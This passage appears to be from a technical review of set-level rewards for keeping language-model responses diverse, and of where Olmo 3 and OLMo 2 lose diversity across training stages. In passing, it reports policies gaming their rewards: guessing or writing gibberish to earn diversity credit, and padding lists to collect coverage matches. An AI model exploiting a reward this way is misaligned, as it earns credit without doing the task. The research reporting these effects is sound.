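The method also adds a diversity reward. An embedding model measures how far each response is from the average of a small subgroup, and the most distant response gets the largest bonus. Like a set-level reward, this bonus depends on the other responses.

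The table shows the two parts separately for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Style is a model judge's rating out of 5 for how well the response fits the character's way of speaking. Clusters are groups of responses with similar meanings.

| Training | Style | Clusters per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.28 |
| GRPO with scores | 4.88 | 1.98 |
| Pairwise reward only | 4.97 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise reward and diversity reward | 4.99 | 2.27 |
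| Scores and diversity reward | 4.22 | 7.67 |

Training with the pairwise reward alone slightly improved style but produced fewer response clusters than training with scores. Adding the diversity reward raised the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27, so it accounts for all of the full method's advantage over GRPO in variety. The model still produced fewer clusters than before training. So did the two smaller models, which averaged 4.08 and 3.53 clusters before training, 3.02 and 2.04 after the full method, and 2.39 and 1.39 after GRPO.

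The pairwise-only model did no better than GRPO, which suggests that comparison alone doesn't protect diversity. The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of using comparisons instead of scores, because the pairwise method also favors short winners and discards inconsistent pairs, and the scoring judge uses a somewhat different prompt.

Training on scores with the diversity reward produced by far the most clusters, but made style much worse. Cao and colleagues conclude that without comparisons, the diversity reward can dominate training. GRPO's standardization may explain why. The scoring judge gives whole numbers from 0 to 5, and once a model has learned the task, every response in a group will often get the same top score. The diversity bonus is then the only reward that varies within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it full strength however small its weight.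 In the pairwise method, every pair that remains has a winner and a loser, so the preference reward always varies too.

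## Experiments that reward a set of responses together

A reward can depend on a whole group of responses instead of scoring each one separately. Such a reward can count a repeated idea only once, which a ranking by quality doesn't do.

### Ranking a list and covering a set

Suppose a policy produces three gift suggestions:

- Give a potted fern.
- Give them a fern in a pot.
- Give a small toolkit.

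A reward model gives the two fern responses 2.0 each and the toolkit response 1.6, so a ranking by quality puts the toolkit response last. GRPO gives each fern response an advantage of 0.71 and the toolkit response −1.41. Its update therefore makes the toolkit response less likely, even though it is the only one with a different idea.

A coverage reward counts the different good ideas in a set. The two fern responses together score 1, and either one with the toolkit scores 2. The toolkit is the most useful of the three responses by this standard, because it raises the score of any set that lacks it.

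### How a set's score reaches each response

Set reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the average score *f* of a set of *n* independent samples:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

Sampling many separate sets for every prompt would be expensive. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reuse the same samples in many sets:

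1. Sample *N* responses to the prompt, where *N* is larger than *n*.
2. Form sets of *n* responses from them, using either every possible set or a random selection.
3. Score each set with *f*.
4. Average the scores to get a baseline, and subtract it from each set's score to get that set's advantage.
5. Give each response the average advantage of the sets that contain it.
6. Use this number in place of the usual advantage in GRPO or a similar algorithm.

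The three gifts form three sets of two. The pair of ferns scores 1, and each pair of a fern and the toolkit scores 2. The baseline is the mean score, 1.67, so the pair of ferns has an advantage of −0.67 and each mixed pair has 0.33. Each gift's advantage is the average over the pairs it belongs to, which is −0.17 for each fern and 0.33 for the toolkit. This update makes the toolkit more likely, whereas GRPO's makes it less likely.

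Fixed scores for each response could not have the same effect throughout training, because if toolkits became more common than ferns, the ferns would start to receive the extra credit. Orney and colleagues proved that their procedure gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, up to a constant factor.

### Poly-EPO

Orney and colleagues designed Poly-EPO for problems that people can solve in several ways. It scores a set by

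$$f=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r(x,y_i)\Big)\cdot\frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}$$

where *r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A small language model acts as the judge, reading all the responses to a problem and grouping them by reasoning strategy. In the mathematics experiments, eight responses gave 70 sets of four. Scoring all 70 is cheap because the judge groups the responses only once.

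A simpler method adds a diversity bonus to each response's own reward. A wrong response with a new strategy then gains probability only if its bonus outweighs its lack of reward. If the bonus is at most 0.5, that can't happen once more than half of the model's responses are correct. Multiplying a set's accuracy by its diversity avoids this limit, because a wrong response can share a set with correct ones. Orney and colleagues want this optimism about new strategies, since one may fail several times before it works.

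The shared credit can also reward mistakes. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct and use the same strategy, while the eighth uses a different strategy and is wrong. A set of four correct responses scores 1 × 1/4, or 0.25. A set of three correct responses and the wrong one scores 3/4 × 2/4, or 0.375. The wrong response therefore gets an advantage of about +0.06, and each correct one gets about −0.01.

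GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object that maximizing such a product may not maximize accuracy. In the same example, if one strategy always works, another always fails and the policy is correct with probability *s*, the average score of a set of four is s(2 − s³)/4. This is highest when *s* is 79%, so the highest-scoring policy would fail about a fifth of the time. With two working strategies and one failing one, it would fail about 7% of the time. A set with no correct responses still scores zero, so the objective never rewards variety without any accuracy.

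Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus a diversity bonus from the same judge. On six benchmarks, Poly-EPO raised pass@k by up to 20%, and the gains grew with the number of attempts. From about 32 attempts, both baselines did worse than the base model.

The number of different strategies among correct responses rose steadily under Poly-EPO, stayed flat with the bonus and began to fall after about 200 steps of GRPO. The same judge model both set the diversity reward and counted the strategies, so some of the rise could come from learning what that judge labels as different. Pass@k doesn't depend on the judge, so it is stronger evidence.

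Two tasks with unlimited solutions gave clearer results. In one, the model had to find any pair of numbers that satisfies an equation, and in the other, a way to split up a multiplication. GRPO soon converged on a single successful strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many.

Poly-EPO's final answers also agreed with one another less often. Since most of the benchmark problems have one correct answer, much of this extra variety must be among wrong answers. A majority vote over many samples was still at least as accurate as under GRPO.

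Part of Poly-EPO's lead over GRPO could come from a difference in how the loss was normalized. The GRPO baseline divided each response's loss by that response's length, while Poly-EPO divided by the same fixed length for every response, as Dr.GRPO does. Dr.GRPO alone beat GRPO on pass@k with Qu and colleagues' 8B model.

During training, the policy sometimes guessed an answer without reasoning or wrote unintelligible text, and a judge might count either as a new strategy. Orney and colleagues told the judge to put such responses in a separate group that gets no diversity credit. This prevents the exploits they had noticed, but they acknowledge that a policy could learn others.

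*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) drops the diversity measure. The model produces several attempts, then combines a set of them into a final answer. A set's score is the share of final answers produced from it that are correct, so an unusual attempt earns credit only if it helps. With the same training compute, the method used parallel attempts up to 11 times more efficiently than GRPO and scored up to 15% higher when the model also combined its attempts. But it needs a final answer that a program can check, and it gives no credit for a second good answer once the first is enough.

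### Several answers in one output

A model sampled three times often gives the same answer each time. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write several answers in one output, after a single stretch of reasoning. The reward is the number of correct answers, and a separate format reward discourages duplicates.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per output on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model lists possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, and several can be right. In a modified version of the question-answering dataset HotPotQA, each question has one right answer, but some of the information needed to find it is missing. In MBPP, the model writes short programs. The baseline is the same model trained with a scalar reward to give one answer, which was either sampled three times or prompted for three answers at once.

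| Task | Model | Correct answers per set | Tokens per set | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One-answer model, three samples | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| DDXPlus | One-answer model, prompted for three | 0.67 | 695 | 42% |
| DDXPlus | Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |
| HotPotQA | One-answer model, three samples | 0.17 | 1,466 | 19% |
| HotPotQA | One-answer model, prompted for three | 0.23 | 551 | 17% |
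| HotPotQA | Trained for three answers | 0.27 | 544 | 19% |
| MBPP | One-answer model, three samples | 0.98 | 512 | 29% |
| MBPP | One-answer model, prompted for three | 0.95 | 695 | 35% |
| MBPP | Trained for three answers | 1.35 | 235 | 49% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a random sample for rows with three samples, and of the first answer for the other rows. On DDXPlus, the count of correct answers seems to include repeated diagnoses only once, since three samples that are each right half the time would otherwise contain 1.5 correct answers on average.

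Models trained to give several answers found more correct ones on every task than models trained to give one. On DDXPlus, however, their first answer was less accurate than a sample from the one-answer model, 42% compared with 50%. Prompting the one-answer model for three answers caused the same drop, so the set reward probably didn't cause it. The change of prompt also accounts for most of the reduction in tokens on DDXPlus and HotPotQA. The set reward itself added 0.12 correct answers per set on DDXPlus, 0.04 on HotPotQA and 0.40 on MBPP.

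A policy can give three different answers in each output without varying from one sample to the next. For example, it could answer every request for gift ideas with "fern, toolkit, cookbook", which would have no diversity across outputs. A user who asked for only one gift idea might always get the fern.

Puri and colleagues tested this in part by comparing 30 one-answer samples with ten outputs of three answers each. On DDXPlus, the 30 samples contained about four different diagnoses on average, and the ten outputs contained about eight. Since each output had only three answers, the outputs differed from one another. The test doesn't show whether the model would give varied responses when asked for only one answer.

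On MBPP, two programs count as different if their syntax trees differ, even if they use the same method. Puri and colleagues show three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate values they store. The third repeatedly divides the numbers by ten. All three count as different, but a reader would probably see only two methods.

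### Several rewards at once

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, keep the format of several answers per output but define differences between them through the reward. Many tasks have several rewards, such as one for each test that a program must pass. Training normally combines these into one number with fixed weights. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) draws the weights at random many times, takes the best answer in the set under each draw, and averages the results:

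$$R(S)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y\in S}\;w^{\top}r(x,y)\Big]$$

Here *S* is the set of answers, *r* the list of rewards for one answer and *w* the random weights, which add up to 1.

Suppose people rate gifts for beauty and usefulness. A fern gets 1 for beauty and 0 for usefulness, a toolkit gets the reverse, and a lamp gets 0.6 for both. With equal fixed weights, the lamp scores highest at 0.6, and the other two score 0.5. Under VPO, a pair of lamps scores 0.6, a pair of ferns scores 0.5, and a fern with a toolkit scores 0.75, because one or the other scores well under most weightings.

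VPO was compared with GRPO on four tasks, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the best score among 30 candidate answers, scored with the fixed weights used to train GRPO. "Several answers, fixed reward" refers to the method of Puri and colleagues. Max-at-k training rewards separate samples using the scalar score of the best one.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Several answers, fixed reward | Max-at-k training | VPO |
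|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.436 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue, questions with several steps | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.633 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA, chains of clues | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.267 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL, calls to software tools | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on every task, but max-at-k training achieved much of the same gain on three of them with a scalar reward, and beat VPO on those three when there were only three candidates. Rewarding the best member of a group may therefore matter more than having several kinds of reward, at least when the number of candidates is small. In the maze, the untrained model did better than every trained one at 30 candidates, so VPO limited the decline caused by training but did not prevent it.

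Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also measured how far apart the candidates' rewards were. VPO's rewards had the widest spread among the trained models on the maze and ToolRL, but not on the other two tasks. A wide spread can come from good answers with different strengths or from a mixture of good and bad answers, so spread alone doesn't measure useful variety.

VPO needs three answers for each output, so it gets more reward information than GRPO from the same number of outputs. To check whether this explains VPO's lead, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave GRPO three times as many outputs on MuSiQue. GRPO's best score with three candidates rose from 0.741 to 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779. But VPO scored only 0.742 on this measure in the main experiment, and the 0.037 difference between its two scores is more than twice its 0.016 lead over GRPO.

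VPO gives the same advantage to every token in an output, so if an output contains two useless answers and an excellent one, all three become more likely. In a separate test on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GRPO was more accurate with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

The most important result for preference training comes from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, who tried VPO on UltraFeedback with five rewards from ArmoRM. VPO's best scores were no better than those of the scalar baselines, although it gained the most from extra candidates. Having five rewards didn't raise the best scores because they nearly always agreed on which response was better, so changing their weights hardly changed the winner.

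### A distribution over reward functions

VPO's random weights are one way to express uncertainty about what counts as good. GX-Chen and colleagues generalize this idea in a method called ROSA (randomized objectives, set actions). They replace the single reward with a distribution ρ over reward functions and sample several independent responses. Each reward function takes the best of them:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\Big[\max_i R(y_i)\Big]$$

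One reward function credits each response with the best score in the group minus the best score without that response. A weak response therefore gets no credit for appearing beside a strong one. A duplicate gets none either, because removing one of two equally good responses leaves the best score unchanged.

To favor diverse responses, the objective needs both multiple reward functions and a maximum over the rewards in each group of responses. With a single reward function, a policy that always gives the same highest-reward response is still optimal. With many reward functions but no maximum, training depends only on their average. With both, if each of *m* equally likely reward functions accepts a different response, the best policy gives each of those responses a probability of 1/*m* for any group size of two or more.

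If the reward functions have unequal probabilities, larger groups make the best policy more varied. Suppose 80% of people accept only a fern and 20% only a toolkit. The formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derived gives the fern a probability of 80% and the toolkit 20% for groups of two, but 55% and 45% for groups of eight. The usual objective with a beta of 0.1 would almost eliminate the toolkit.

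The match with people's choices is exact only for two options. In the imagined survey on income inequality, four answers had 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If each person accepts only one answer, groups of two responses give those answers probabilities of about 73%, 26%, 1% and 0%, and groups of eight give about 35%, 25%, 22% and 17%. A small group can still eliminate a minority answer, while a large one gives it a higher probability than its share of support.

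One experiment used mathematics problems and four reward functions, each of which rewarded correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary policy gradient training on the average reward produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four length ranges and had the same overall pass@k as ordinary training.

In another test, eight judges checked each response, but only six, three or one of them had the right answer, and the model didn't know which. ROSA coped better with the wrong judges than either ordinary training or methods that trust a response only when the judges agree. Keeping several candidate answers helps here even though only one is correct, because the model can't tell from the judges which one it is.

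ROSA doesn't need a measure of difference between texts, but developers must supply the reward functions, which determine what kind of variety the policy keeps. Rewarding different lengths produces responses of different lengths, which may all contain the same idea. Developers could use Halpern and colleagues' calibrated sets of reward functions, which represent how many people prefer each response, but combining them with ROSA has not been shown to work in these experiments. Large groups can also slow learning, because no response gets credit once a group contains two equally good responses for every reward function.

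### Contested questions

For some questions, people want to see several positions in one response. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models to cover the views within the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. The model writes a list of perspectives and then a summary. Its reward depends mainly on how many reference perspectives the list covers, with smaller rewards for avoiding repetition and for correct formatting.

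An embedding model decides whether a perspective matches a reference. At first, several rewordings of one view could each match a reference, so Fu and colleagues limited each perspective to one reference and each reference to one perspective. Without this rule, a 3B model's coverage score fell from 54.6 to 39.4 on questions with five reference perspectives.

The 3B model also shows the trade-off between coverage and uniqueness. Coverage is a separate model's estimate of how well the response supports each reference, and uniqueness is the share of perspectives that don't repeat another one.

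| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage, 5 perspectives | Coverage, 10 perspectives | Uniqueness, 5 perspectives | Uniqueness, 10 perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0% | 99.2% |

A small reward for uniqueness made the responses less repetitive without reducing coverage, but with a large one, the responses left out many views. Without a uniqueness reward, the responses kept growing longer after about 20 training steps, which Fu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to collect more matches by writing more.

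The trained Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 on coverage, averaged over questions with different numbers of perspectives. The untrained model scored 27.3 when prompted for several perspectives, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same kind of prompt. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.441 to 0.428. Training the 8B model used eight H100 GPUs.

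These results don't isolate the effect of the set reward, because Fu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with an ordinary scalar preference reward. Their models also learned from 16,000 example responses before reinforcement learning, and the main test questions come from the same dataset as the training data. A language model wrote most of the reference perspectives, and human annotators then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues warn that these perspectives may favor majority values. A model can also earn full coverage without expressing any view missing from the reference list.

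## Where released models lose diversity during training

Released models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in turn, and any of these stages could reduce the diversity of their responses. A few developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage, so researchers can measure how much diversity is lost at each one. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, measured how much the responses differed in wording, meaning and logical content, and calculated their Vendi Score.

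### Three routes from one base model

The checkpoints belong to three lineages with the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before answering. They were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models, then trained with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and finally trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but their fine-tuning examples came from more sources, and their 260,000 preference pairs included longer conversations. RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

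The table shows how much each stage changed the average difference in meaning between responses, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The base model's 16 responses had a Vendi Score of about 3.4, meaning they were as diverse as about 3.4 completely distinct responses. The finished Think and Instruct models scored about 1.8. Think kept 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems, but only 22% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, and 20% on XSum, a set of news articles to summarize.

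RL-Zero kept far more diversity but improved much less. Its six versions solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. Some of RL-Zero's diversity may have survived because training changed the model so little.

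### The same pairwise stage, two different losses

DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity from Instruct and only 4% from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training, which had already removed so much of Think's diversity that DPO had little left to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a larger share of Instruct's remaining diversity, about 37% compared with about 10% for Think.

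They suggest that when a model is already narrow, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what it usually produces, so the gradients are small. The DPO loss doesn't guarantee small gradients, because every pair has the same weight at the start of training, however narrow the model is. The gradient could still be small for pairs whose two responses are very similar.

Instruct's results on separate tasks are better evidence that DPO removes the most diversity where the most remains. On six tasks, Instruct had lost less than a quarter of the base model's diversity before DPO, and DPO removed another 45% on average. On seven tasks it had already lost nearly half or more, and DPO removed only 8%. The pattern also holds as a share of the diversity that remained before DPO, which removed 51% of it in the first group and 21% in the second. These figures come from one training run with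 one set of pairs, so differences in the pairwise loss can't explain the gap between the groups, though the tasks differ in other ways. On GSM8K, DPO raised diversity by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

The table also simplifies Instruct's first stage, which started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint. That checkpoint had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. Further fine-tuning on broader data raised this to 62%, and DPO then removed almost all of the gain. The increase is the study's best evidence that training data affect diversity, because supervised fine-tuning lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the dataset.

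So the pairwise loss doesn't determine how much diversity a model loses. But DPO's effect on Instruct was large, and a different loss might have removed less diversity when trained on the same pairs.

### Lost errors and lost answers

On the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much the correct responses alone differed in meaning. The loss of diversity that remains among these responses is real narrowing, because it doesn't come from removing wrong answers. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model.

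| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, explicit instructions | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP, short programs | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
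| HumanEval, programs | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the diversity values in the paper's results. The paper's text gives lower shares for some tasks, including 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. On MBPP, a comparison of program structure also suggests real narrowing. The average structural difference between correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

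The low figure for HumanEval may be misleading, because the two figures for correct programs probably cover different sets of problems. With 16 attempts, the base model solved only 14% of the problems, probably the easiest ones, while Instruct solved 98%.

A version of RL-Zero that trained longer on code shows why correct programs should be separated from failed ones when measuring diversity. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Its programs as a whole had a diversity of 0.439, slightly higher than the base model's, but most of that diversity came from programs that failed. The diversity among its correct programs was only 0.071, lower than Instruct's.

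Variety among correct answers also affects how much a model gains from repeated attempts. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between RL-Zero and Think with its reasoning turned off, which each solved about 49% of the algebra problems on the first attempt. Taking the most common answer added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think, and RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied.

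Karouzos and colleagues turned off Think's reasoning to test whether the answer format limits diversity. On most tasks, the answers stayed about as similar to each other as before, so they conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that suppressing reasoning never restores diversity. Their summarization results contradict the second conclusion, since differences in meaning roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks, for example from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts. Quality also fell, with the share of summaries that beat the reference dropping from 98% to 50% on one set of news articles. Much of the added variety may therefore have come from poor summaries.

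### Earlier studies that blamed preference training

Earlier research often traced the loss to one method. Kirk and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF reduced diversity both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attributed the loss to DPO. They had two earlier models, OLMo and OLMo 2, write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts after each training stage, and compared these with 50 human stories per prompt. Both supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced diversity, but two measures that compare a model's stories with the human ones fell most steeply after DPO. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had little further effect on OLMo 2.

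Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied the same OLMo 2 model and found the largest loss of diversity at supervised fine-tuning. Their measure gives a separate language model all but one of the responses and calculates how improbable the last one is under that model. If the responses are very similar, the last one is easy to predict. A second factor lowers the score of incoherent text.

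| Stage of OLMo 2 | General instructions | Prompts chosen for varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the total fall in diversity on general instructions and 63% on the other prompts. The two studies used different prompts, but their different measures may explain more of the disagreement. One of Peeperkorn and colleagues' measures is the share of human stories that lie close to the model's stories in an embedding space. DPO could have lowered this share both by making the model's stories more alike and by moving them away from how people write, and the second change would lower it even if the stories stayed just as varied.

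On story writing, the finetuned checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think and Instruct had lost 56% and 49% of the base model's diversity. DPO then removed 6% in Think and 9% in Instruct. DPO's share of the loss therefore depends on the model, its earlier training and the measure, not on the task alone.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also recovered some of the lost diversity without retraining. At each token, they averaged the finished model's log-probabilities with the base model's, considering only tokens that were already likely under the finished model. This modestly increased the diversity of responses to the same prompt for four of the five models they tried and kept quality about the same.

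### What the released checkpoints can't separate

Think and Instruct differ in their teachers, starting checkpoints and preference pairs, and in whether their examples contain reasoning. Comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered. Karouzos and colleagues also didn't rerun any stage with a scalar or listwise loss in place of DPO, so their results can't show how much the form of the objective matters.

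They also cannot distinguish a drop in errors from real narrowing on tasks without checkable answers. The base model often responds poorly to open-ended requests, and learning to stay on topic would also make responses more alike.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the data more closely. Each of their questions had two reasonable answers expressing opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, and they trained models to favor one side. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant, even on new topics. The models also became worse at answering from the other side when asked to. Both effects grew with more training steps and, for DPO and RLHF, with a weaker KL penalty.

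One-sided data can therefore make a model's responses less varied under very different objectives. The experiment can't be used to rank the objectives, because Dierking and colleagues used DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only on Llama 3.1. It also doesn't show how much variety each objective would keep if the data favored several answers.

A listwise loss can fail on these models too. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained 17 base models with a Plackett-Luce loss that uses average log-probability per token and no reference model. Fourteen, including Olmo 3, collapsed into repeating a token or forms of one word. Ordinary DPO, which is pairwise, caused no such collapse, but SimPO, also pairwise, caused it in two models, so the listwise comparison isn't the only possible cause.

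### Similarity between different models

A model can repeat itself without resembling other models. If ten models each give the same gift suggestion every time, but no two suggest the same gift, none of them has any output diversity, yet a person who asks all ten gets ten ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported that models both repeat themselves and resemble one another. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

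Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, but many rarer comparisons also appeared, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied responses.

Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues object to this baseline too, and instead looked at pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without people's responses to the same prompts, though, we can't tell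 whether models' responses are more alike than people's.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. On their scale, 0 means responses from two models are as different as random pairs, and 1 means they are as similar as two responses from one model. Similarity scored 0.905 for whole-response embeddings, 0.341 on one measure of shared wording and 0.115 for opening phrases. Across releases from 2024 to 2026, models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models moved further apart on 14 of 21.

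These results are also a reason for caution about the exact size of the diversity losses in Olmo 3, since the main measure there compares embeddings of whole responses. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, such embeddings correlated at 0.42 with people's judgments of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for matching individual sentences.

In the two training pipelines that Qiu and colleagues studied, models acquired their own response habits during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then strengthened some and weakened others. Later stages generally made different models' responses more similar in meaning. Shared training data could contribute to this similarity. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, learned partly from GPT models' responses, and other developers who use the same teacher models could end up with similar models whichever preference loss they choose.
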